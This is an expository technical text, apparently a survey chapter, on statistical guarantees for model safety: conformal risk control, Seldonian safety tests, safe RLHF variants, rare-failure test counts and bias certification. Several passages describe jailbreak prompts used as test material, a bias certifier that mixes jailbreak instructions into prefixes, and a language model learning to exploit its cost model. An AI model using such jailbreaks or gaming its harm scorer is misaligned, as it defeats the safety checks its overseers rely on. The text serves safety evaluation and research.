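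The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for testing 100 thresholds, divides δ equally among the tests, as with repeated runs of an algorithm. Each test's share is 0.0005, and a threshold passes if it produces at most 28 wrong answers.

The developer can do better by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. Every test can then use the full 0.05, and a threshold passes with up to 38 wrong answers. This is valid because the procedure must accept the first threshold whose true risk is above 5% before it can accept any other such threshold, and it accepts that first one with probability at most 5%. The population determines which threshold that is, so the number of thresholds doesn't matter.

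| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Equal division | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 675 | 21 | accept | accept |
| 0.74 | 700 | 28 | accept | accept |
| 0.66 | 735 | 38 | reject | accept |
| 0.60 | 765 | 49 | reject | reject |

With these invented counts, testing in order lets the model answer 35 more questions per thousand.

Because the correction covers every setting on the list, the probability that all the accepted settings meet the limit is at least 1 − δ. The developer can therefore use the same data to pick the accepted setting that does best on some other measure, whereas a Seldonian algorithm has to commit to one candidate before its safety test.

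The order must not depend on the calibration data. If it started with the most lenient threshold, the first test would probably fail and the procedure would accept nothing. When it isn't clear where to start, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest several starting points that share δ. They also use a more general scheme in which an accepted setting passes its share of δ on to neighbouring settings.

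One test of this scheme used an image classifier with two settings. One controlled when to flag an image as unlike the training data, and the other how many possible labels to return. The limits were 5% for false flags and 1% for missing the correct label among images that weren't flagged, with δ = 0.1. With 8,000 calibration images and a grid of about a million pairs of settings, the chosen pair broke a limit in 10% of random splits, which equals δ. Dividing δ equally among the pairs would have left each with an error probability of one in ten million.

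The two limits did not require a further division of δ. A pair that breaks one limit is accepted only if it passes the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most δ. Likewise, if a safety test has several constraints and the algorithm returns a model only when it passes the test for each one, every test can use the full δ, so the division described earlier is stricter than necessary.

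### Errors among the answers given

At a threshold of 0.66, the model in the example gets 38 of 735 answers wrong, or 5.2%. The certificate allows this because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. A user who reads only the answers may care more about the error rate among those answers.

Learn then Test can also limit that rate, by counting only the questions the model answers at each threshold. But strict thresholds leave little data. At the full δ, certifying 5% takes at least 59 answers without an error, and dividing δ equally among 100 thresholds raises this to 149. If the model answers only 40 questions at 0.99, a procedure that starts there fails its first test and stops, whatever the results at 0.80. The developer should therefore begin the sequence at a threshold with enough answers. In an image-classification example with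 a 15% limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers.

### Conformal risk control

Learn then Test limits the chance of choosing a bad setting. Conformal risk control instead limits the expected loss on the next case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i and B is the largest possible loss. The formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible result. With 1,000 questions and α = 5%, the total may be at most 50.05, so the developer can allow 49 wrong answers.

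In the proof, we assume that we know the loss on the next case, and choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The actual procedure replaces the unknown loss with B, so it chooses a setting at least as strict. If the loss on each case never increases as λ rises, the stricter setting can't have a higher loss.

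That last step fails when a stricter setting can increase the loss, as it can with the error rate among answers given. If raising the threshold cuts the number of answers from 1,000 to 500 and the number of errors from 30 to 20, the rate rises from 3% to 4%.

The failure can be severe. Suppose there are 10,000 settings, each wrong half the time independently of the others, and 10 calibration cases. At least one setting will almost certainly make no errors on those cases. The formula then bounds its risk at 1/11, or 9.1%, which passes a limit of 10% even though its true risk is 50%. This can't happen if the loss falls steadily as the settings get stricter, because a setting can't do well on the calibration cases while a stricter one does badly.

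One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the procedure much too cautious. Another is to show that changing one calibration case barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that this stability is enough to control the risk, and that a steadily falling loss is one way to achieve it.

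### What the average hides

The expected loss in conformal risk control is an average over both the next case and the draw of the calibration set. A developer usually has only one calibration set, and its threshold may be better or worse than average. For yes/no losses and a continuous confidence score, this variation can be calculated exactly. The table shows it for 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 5%.

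| Rule | Wrong answers allowed | Average true risk | Calibration sets with true risk above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test, equal division | 28 | 2.9% | 0.04% |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 38 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 5.0% | 48% |

Conformal risk control satisfies its guarantee here, although nearly half of all calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true risk exceeds the 5% limit. Most exceed it only slightly, and about 8% give a true risk above 6%. More calibration data would narrow the spread of true risks around 5%, but about half the sets would still exceed the limit.

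Angelopoulos and colleagues set a threshold for a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, aiming to keep the average share of polyp pixels missed at or below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit. Some of that spread comes from measuring the share on only 781 images.

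The expected-risk and high-probability guarantees don't imply each other, as the earlier example with a 2% limit showed. If the largest loss is 1, a high-probability limit of 5% with δ = 0.05 ensures only that the expected risk is below 10%. An expected-risk guarantee suits a company that recalibrates often and cares about its total number of errors. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for years has more reason to choose the high-probability guarantee, even though in the example it allows 11 fewer wrong answers per thousand.

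### Departing from a trusted policy

A setting can also control how far a new policy may depart from an old one. In Conformal Policy Control, Prinster and colleagues start from a safe reference policy, whose true risk is at most α, and an optimised policy of unknown risk. Writing β for the old policy and π for the new one, as in the insulin example, they cap the ratio π/β at a number c. The resulting policy is

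π_c(a | o) ∝ min( π(a | o), c · β(a | o) ),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small c gives the old policy and a very large one gives the new policy.

In the insulin example, the old policy gave a high dose on 10% of days and the new one on 90%. The table shows the effect of different caps.

| Cap c | High-dose days | Days with low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
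| 1/9 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 18.5% |

With a limit of 10%, the best cap is 0.5, but the user doesn't know the values in the last column. The algorithm estimates them by reweighting records from the old policy. As in conformal risk control, it adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and it gives that case the largest weight any action could have. It starts with a small cap c and raises it until the weighted average loss exceeds the limit α, then uses the last c that kept the average within the limit.

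If 1,000 days of records match the expected counts, this procedure stops at a cap of about 0.46, which allows high doses on 31% of days. With 200 days, the imaginary case has more weight, so the procedure allows high doses on only 26% of days.

To use the capped policy, the system draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, c · β/π). If it rejects the action, it draws again. At a cap of 0.46, it accepts every low dose and about 5% of high doses, so it needs about seven draws per decision. Neither policy needs retraining, and the user can change α later by recalibrating c.

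The loss from a given action doesn't depend on c, so the usual proof for steadily falling losses doesn't apply. Prinster and colleagues use stability instead. They prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in c when one record is replaced. If α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the expected loss could be as high as 11.8%. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute after several rounds of policy improvement, so the software treats all past records as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies.

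### Experiments with policy control

The first experiment in the paper tests the extended version of conformal risk control without a policy. It uses answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave to medical questions. The answers are divided into separate claims, and a threshold removes those in which the model has little confidence. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Over 25 random splits, the method kept the average loss at or below the set limit, for every limit from 0.5% to 10%. It retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or the worst-loss remedy, and often many more. Some of the gap with Learn then Test arises because Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee.

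The second experiment used policy control to choose training examples for a regression model, on data about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. An ordinary policy picks the examples the model is least sure about, which here were often infeasible. With a limit of 20%, the capped policy controlled the rate of infeasible choices while the model's error fell, in some cases below the error without a cap. Each run started with only about 10 calibration cases, so with equal weights the imaginary case would account for 9 of the 20 percentage points. The data sets had no feasibility rule, so the researchers invented one.

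In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Infeasible sequences do no harm here beyond wasting trials, so this result is more about efficiency than safety.

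Another experiment compared the capped version with a standard method for optimisation under unknown constraints. With the violation rate limited to 40%, the capped version stayed well below the limit at all three sampling temperatures tested, while the standard method had much higher violation rates. None of the experiments involved people or physical equipment, so they test the calibration method but not the assumption that a user has a safe policy to start from.

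### Models trained by someone else

Prinster and colleagues argue that their method differs most from Seldonian algorithms in being able to make an unsafe model safe to deploy. They write that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm".

This is true if regulating a model means changing its behaviour. But a Seldonian safety test can still be used on third-party models, because it is valid for any fixed model, given fresh data from the right population. A bank can therefore run it on a vendor's credit model without knowing how the vendor trained it. The test can only accept or reject a model, though. With a 10% limit on the rate of low blood sugar, it would almost always reject the new insulin policy, whose rate is 18.5%, while policy control would use part of that policy.

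The restriction also applies only to the safety test itself, not to every procedure built from it. A designer could treat the capped policies as the candidates, choose a cap on one part of the data and run the safety test on the other, or could test increasing caps in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test. With the same 1,000 days of records, δ = 0.05 and Student's t bound, the second approach would allow high doses on about 21% of days, compared with 31% under policy control. This is a Seldonian (strictly, quasi-Seldonian) way to regulate a third party's policy. It gives a high-probability guarantee but permits a smaller change than policy control does.

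Policy control also needs the probability that each policy assigns to an action, which a vendor may not disclose, whereas the safety test for a classifier needs only decisions and outcomes. The reference policy must also have a risk of at most α, and the user may need a safety test to establish that.

### Filtering unsupported claims

Systems built on language models offer many settings of this kind, because they can withhold an answer or remove part of it. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests a system that searches Wikipedia up to three times, writes an answer and splits it into claims. It scores each claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages and removes claims below a threshold. The loss is 1 if any remaining claim lacks support. Removing claims can't increase this loss, so conformal calibration applies.

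The strictest target was for 95% of responses to be fully supported, or α = 5%. Each test used 30 questions for calibration and 30 for evaluation. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, averaged over 100 splits of the same 60 questions per data set.

| Questions from | Responses left empty | Fully supported, among answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49% | 95.6% |
| HotpotQA | 64% | 95.2% |
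| Natural Questions | 83% | 89.1% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 65.3% of answers were fully supported before filtering. The filter raised this to 89.1% of the answers shown, but left five out of six questions unanswered. This result is consistent with the 95% target because an empty response counts as fully supported, and only about 2% of all questions led to an answer with an unsupported claim.

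Certifying a 5% limit on the second figure would require 59 answered questions, but only about five of the 30 calibration questions would produce an answer at this threshold. The meaning of "supported" is also uncertain, because each model judged the support for its own claims.

Some loss of answers is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit for systems that withhold whole answers. If the average loss is μ before withholding and the largest loss is 1, the system must withhold at least

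(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers to bring the risk among the rest down to α. This minimum is enough only if every withheld answer is completely wrong. For a model with 72 billion parameters that extracted names from news text, μ was 0.24, so a limit of 10% meant withholding at least 15.6%. More calibration data can't lower this figure.

On Natural Questions, the same formula gives 27% as the minimum share of empty responses needed to reach 89.1% support. The filter left 83% empty, even though it could also repair an answer by removing one bad claim. Most of the empty responses therefore result from a score that separates supported from unsupported claims poorly. For instance, a claim with the wrong date can closely resemble the passage that contradicts it.

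Better scores can greatly reduce how many tasks a model must refuse to meet a risk limit. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), a rule based on the model's own uncertainty about its text had to refuse over 80% of programming tasks to meet a risk limit. The paper's method met the same limit while refusing about 30%.

The choice of bound can also reduce the number of answers a model gives. Kotte tested thresholds in a fixed order on 716 combinations of model, data set, score and limit. At limits below 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold for 51 combinations, the Maurer–Pontil bound for 72 and a betting test for 80. The first threshold tested could have as few as 20 answers. For a limit of 10% and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's bound as used there needs 150 answers even without errors, so some sequences may have stopped at the first test even though a later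 threshold would have passed. For yes/no losses, the exact binomial test would have needed only 22.

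## Fine-tuning a language model under a limit on expected harm

Developers can filter out claims after a language model has written them. They can also change what the model writes by training it further on human judgements, with a safety test at the end. High-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (HC-RLHF), developed at the University of Massachusetts in 2025, does this using the Seldonian design of candidate selection and safety test.

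### Two scores from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned from example replies. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score r. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

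1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A lead of two points means people prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write replies with high scores and penalizes it for moving too far from the starting model.

A single score has to trade helpfulness against harm, since the most complete answer to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings, with higher costs for more harmful replies. Annotators also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and extra terms in the cost model's training loss push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it.

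"Safe RLHF" first sets a strict constraint that every reply must have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the paper limits the mean cost instead. Training maximises the mean reward minus λ times the mean cost, and λ rises while the mean cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. After three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts added before the second and third, the share of replies that people labelled harmful had fallen from 53% to 2.5%.

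Safe RLHF has no statistical bound. HC-RLHF adds one, with the constraint function

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a random prompt, y the model's reply, C the cost score and τ the limit.

### A wide margin in training, a narrow one in the test

During candidate selection, HC-RLHF enforces a stricter constraint than the user's:

(mean cost) + K(δ) · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

The factor K has two terms,

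K(δ) = 4 · t₁₋δ,B₋₁ / √B + 2 · t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ / √n,

where B is the number of replies in a training batch and n the number of prompts in the safety test. The second term is twice the test's own margin, the same doubling as in the grade study. The first allows for noise in the batches. The designers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

With B = 128, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, the two terms are 0.46 and 0.04, so K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the training target is a mean cost about 5 points below τ.

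In the safety test, the candidate replies to each held-out prompt, the cost model scores the replies, and the algorithm computes a Student's t bound on the mean score. With 4,000 prompts and the same standard deviation, the margin is only 0.2 points. A candidate that reaches its training target will almost certainly pass.

Including the standard deviation in the constraint also changes which replies training discourages. For a reply d standard deviations above the mean, an extra point of harm counts 1 + K · d times as much as under a plain limit on the mean. With K = 0.5, it counts double for a reply two standard deviations above the mean and not at all for one two standard deviations below. Training slightly discourages replies that are safer still, because they also increase the spread.

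### The theorem and its assumptions

By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model with a mean cost above τ is at most δ. The proof is the same as the one for the grade predictor.

It assumes independent prompts from a distribution that stays the same after deployment. The designers acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would shift that distribution. Records in preference data are also not all independent, because many share a prompt. For example, four replies to one prompt give six comparisons. Developers should therefore split the data by prompt so that the same prompt can't appear in both the training data and the test data.

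HC-RLHF's second assumption, that the sample mean is normally distributed, makes it quasi-Seldonian. With 4,000 prompts this is reasonable unless a few replies have extremely high costs. The designers mention Hoeffding's bound as an alternative for scores with a known range. If developers clipped costs to between −30 and 30, the margin under Hoeffding's bound would be 1.0 point instead of 0.2. Training already aims about 5 points below the limit, so the larger margin needed for an exact guarantee on the clipped score would make little difference.

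Developers must also fix the cost model before the test, without using the test data. If they fitted it to comparisons from the test prompts, its scores on those prompts might not be typical of its scores on new ones. They must keep the language model's sampling settings fixed too, because a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, can change the mean cost without changing any parameter.

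### Experiments with three small models

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF used the same reward and cost models. When the cost model classed both methods' replies as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's reply higher 70% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, also compared replies from the two methods. The 1.5B model's results followed a similar pattern to those in the table.

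| Criterion | Base model | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 83 safety prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Overall, 83 safety prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 25% | 29% |
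| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is clear, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. If the methods were equally harmless, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The comparison also provides little evidence about the safety test, because HC-RLHF trains under a stricter constraint, and that alone could explain its safer replies.

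In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each method at each of five values of τ, using 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples. They then measured the mean cost on a large held-out set.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Safe RLHF does little to push the mean cost far below the limit τ, because λ falls once the cost is under it. A developer could make it safer by aiming a few points lower, but would need a test to know whether that was enough. The table is only an illustration, because it has one run per limit. Even if HC-RLHF's failure rate were the same at every limit, five successes would be consistent with a rate of up to 45%.

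The direct test of whether the failure rate stays within δ used the smallest model, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and training sets of 1,000 resampled records. None of the 30 trials returned an unsafe model. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is only just below the 10% that δ allows.

All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the same algorithm without the test would have had the same perfect record. The experiment shows only that the margin in training was wide enough. To check the test itself, the researchers would need candidates with mean costs slightly above τ.

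### What a negative mean allows

Suppose 95% of a model's replies have a cost of −10 and the other 5% are very harmful, with a cost of +20. The mean cost is −8.5, so with τ = 0 the model easily passes the safety test. It also meets the stricter training constraint, because adding half the standard deviation of 6.5 to the mean gives only about −5.2. With these two cost values, the training constraint allows up to about 15% of replies to be harmful, and the limit on the mean allows up to a third.

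Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for very safe replies making up for unsafe ones in the average. Their remedy, RePO, penalises only the positive part of the cost, so a reply with a cost of −10 counts the same as one with a cost of 0. They used Dai and colleagues' published cost model to measure the mean cost and the share of replies with a cost above zero.

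| Starting model and method | Mean cost | Replies with cost above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 9% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 4% |

The first model would pass HC-RLHF's test at τ = 0 with 4,000 similar prompts, even if its costs had a standard deviation of 100. The certificate would be correct, although the same cost model classifies nearly a quarter of the language model's replies as unsafe. For Alpaca-7B, the two methods' mean costs differ by little more than a point, but RePO produces less than half as many unsafe replies.

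Lowering τ doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B using Safe RLHF with τ = −10, and 7% of its replies still had a cost above zero. HC-RLHF's models did better, with 97–99% of replies classed as safe, but their certificates don't guarantee that percentage.

### Limiting the share of harmful replies

A user who cares about the number of bad replies can constrain it directly:

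g(θ) = Pr(C(x, y) > c) − α,

where c is the cut-off for a harmful reply and α the largest acceptable share. Each test reply is now a yes/no result, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies and the test no longer needs a normal approximation. With 4,000 prompts, α = 1% and δ = 0.1, a model passes if at most 31 replies exceed the cut-off. The model with 5% of its replies at +20 would produce about 200.

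Limiting the mean harm score is a poor substitute for limiting the share of harmful replies, even when the score can't go below zero. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a mean of at most μ allows almost μ/c of replies to score above the cut-off c. If the mean is at most 0.1, nearly 10% of replies can score just above 1. If scores can be negative, any share of replies below 100% can be harmful, because low enough scores on the rest can keep the mean within the limit.

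The share is harder to use in training because a tiny change in the model usually moves no reply across the cut-off, so the observed share has a gradient of zero. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the yes/no count with a smoother function that is never below it. If the average of this function is at most α, so is the share on the same examples.

The test used 5,000 safe replies and allowed at most 5% of them to become noticeably less likely than under the starting model. Half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B to classify film reviews raised the share of harmful replies to dangerous prompts from 35% to 55%, while the constrained version kept it at 34%. The 34% is compatible with the 5% limit because the constraint limits deterioration, and the starting model was already producing harmful replies. The method works on a fixed set of examples and has no confidence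 bound.

HC-RLHF could use the share of replies whose cost exceeds c without a smooth substitute. Its training algorithm needs only a number for each reply, which can be 1 if the cost exceeds c and 0 otherwise. If harmful replies are rare, though, most batches will contain few 1s to learn from. A developer could also train with the mean cost and use the share only in the safety test, whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate model was found.

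Chittepu, who also led the work on HC-RLHF, introduced a different method, RAD, in the 2026 paper. RAD compares the fine-tuned model's whole distribution of costs, from the safest replies to the most harmful, with the starting model's. It adds up the improvements along the distribution and requires them to total at least κ.

This sum leaves out any part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose κ = 10 and the safest 95% of the distribution improves by 12 points while the most harmful 5% worsens by 20. The total is 0.95 · 12 = 11.4, which is more than κ, so the constraint holds. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the omitted part to vanish, and report that it typically approaches zero as training converges. Versions of RAD that give more weight to the most harmful replies are less prone to this problem. One of them produced 97% safe replies, compared with 93% for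 Safe RLHF, but a version focused on a single point of the distribution produced only 88%.

RAD uses a more informative constraint than HC-RLHF, but it has no held-out test and so doesn't provide HC-RLHF's certificate. A developer could still run a safety test on the finished model. A developer could also test the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

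### Another meaning of "certifiable"

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use the word for a result about optimisation. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces Safe RLHF's changing λ with a fixed one and maximises

(mean reward) − λ · max(mean cost − d, 0),

where d is the limit. Their theorem concerns the best possible solution of this problem. If rewards lie between −R and R, they claim that its mean cost is at most d + ε whenever λ ≥ R/ε.

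The theorem uses the idea that exceeding the limit by v adds a penalty of λv, so it raises the objective only if the reward increases by more than λv. But rewards between −R and R can differ by 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε, twice the stated value. For R = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ must be at least 2,000.

Even with the factor corrected, the theorem would not be a statistical certificate. It assumes a perfect optimiser and exact averages rather than estimates from a sample, and it includes no failure probability δ. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, and their training has no step that rejects a model over the limit. A trained model can therefore exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem.

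However, their cost score would suit a safety test. It comes from a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled replies and lies between 0 and 1, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones only to a limited extent. If the mean is at most 0.02, at most 4% of replies can score above 0.5. Hoeffding's margin is only 0.017 with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1.

In 1,172 comparisons, people judged CS-RLHF's reply less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22. The second result is weaker evidence because CS-RLHF's own cost model scored the replies.

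### The zero point and the judge

All these constraints depend on a learned score, and HC-RLHF's theorem takes that score as given. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. The HC-RLHF experiments left out the loss terms that use these labels and trained the cost model on comparisons alone. The comparison loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score would fit the data equally well. A model with a mean score of −3 would pass at τ = 0, but this shift would raise its mean to +2 and make it fail, although its replies would be the same.

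Developers can fix the zero point by scoring replies that people have labelled and setting τ accordingly. They can also limit the new model's mean harm score relative to the old model's on the same prompts. Any offset shared by all replies to a prompt then cancels, even if it differs between prompts.

A cost score learned from human labels doesn't always agree with people's judgments. On held-out data, Dai and colleagues' final cost model matched the safety labels 86% of the time and the harm rankings 70% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time.

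Pandit and colleagues found much worse agreement on their own prompts. Of the 1,000 replies they collected from a Safe RLHF model, human experts judged at least 714 safe, but Dai and colleagues' cost model classed only 94 as safe. It often penalised harmless replies that contained words such as "dangerous". These errors make a certificate harder to get. Classing an unsafe reply as safe is the dangerous error, and the experts judged 8 of the 94 replies unsafe.

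Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons. Five replies to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe reply that ranks as more harmful than other safe ones could score above zero. They count each label once, but the formula printed in the Safe RLHF paper includes two label terms for every comparison. If the scores could be fitted freely, those terms would be strong enough to stop safe replies from scoring above zero in this way. Their argument does apply to a cost model trained without labels.

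Training can make the score even less reliable. The language model learns to write replies that the cost model rates as harmless, and some of these may be harmful replies that the cost model scores too low. The cost model can therefore be less accurate on the candidate's replies than on ordinary ones. Held-out prompts don't correct for this, since HC-RLHF uses the same cost model in training and in the test. If 2% of replies should get a cost of +20 but get −10, the certified mean is 0.6 points too low, however many prompts the test contains. A separate cost model for the test, trained on other people's judgements, would be harder to exploit by accident. Human labels on some of the candidate's replies would also make it possible to correct for the cost model's errors.

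Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, give a guarantee about the true reward, which nobody observes. The user supplies preference data and an initial policy, and their algorithm, POSTPI, returns a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward with probability at most δ. They tested it on simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium, not on language models. As in the insulin study, the guarantee is only relative to the initial policy.

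## Bounding rare failures of a language model

With 4,000 prompts, a developer can certify that at most 1% of replies are harmful. That limit is far too loose for the worst failures, such as helping someone build a weapon or deleting a company's records. The rarer a failure is, the more tests it takes to bound its rate.

### How many tests a small rate needs

Suppose a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To certify a limit on p after a clean result, this chance must be at most δ for a model exactly at the limit, which gives

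n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 such tests.

If the team wants to allow one failure, it needs the n at which a model at the limit has a 5% chance of failing at most once:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

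For p = 1/10,000, this gives about 47,400 tests. Allowing failures requires more tests but reduces the chance of rejecting a good model through bad luck.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to certify 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The team has to choose the row before testing. If it plans 30,000 tests but extends to 47,400 whenever it sees one failure, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

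A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 100,000 failures in a billion uses, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day. Certifying an average of at most one failure per billion uses would take 3 billion clean tests. Certifying at most a 5% chance of any failure in a billion uses would take about 58 billion, because the failure rate would have to be about twenty times lower. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents, cites a 1993 analysis by Littlewood and Strigini, who found that demonstrating very small failure probabilities by testing takes very many trials.

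Public safety benchmarks can be too small to reveal rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 59% chance of a perfect score on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or 1 in 701, on the rate of harmful answers. The paper treats that bound as the real result of the test. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the same practice in medicine to Eypasch and colleagues, who in 1995 urged doctors to report upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred.

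These sample sizes are also valid only if the team knows what to count as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. The classical Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 3,000 coding sessions reveal 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, the estimated chance that the next session reveals a new kind is 0.4%. The paper replaces this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. Its experiment treats 4,961 recorded coding sessions as the whole population, so that the bound can be compared with the true probability in each of 1,000 simulated evaluations.

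### A certificate for biased answers

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, bound how often a language model gives biased answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The user supplies a distribution of prompts and a bias detector. Each sample then takes three steps:

1. Draw a random prefix.
2. Put it in front of two prompts that are identical except for the group. For example, both ask the model to complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman.
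3. Run the detector on the two answers, which it classes as biased or unbiased.

After 50 samples, the tool computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose parameters are secret.

The researchers used three distributions of prefixes. The first draws random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The second starts from a well-known jailbreak, inserts instructions from other jailbreaks at random and changes a few tokens. The third adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the jailbreak, which is possible only with open models. The prompts came from 250 sentences about professions in the BOLD data set and 48 stereotypes about Black and white people in the Decoding Trust data set.

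The researchers tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. For six of them, the table compares ordinary test results on BOLD with the certified intervals, averaged over the 250 sentences. All figures are the percentage of results that were unbiased.

| Model | Tested, no prefix | Tested, main jailbreak | Certified, random prefixes | Certified, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 92–100 | 92–100 |
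| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 99.8 | 93–100 | 92–100 |
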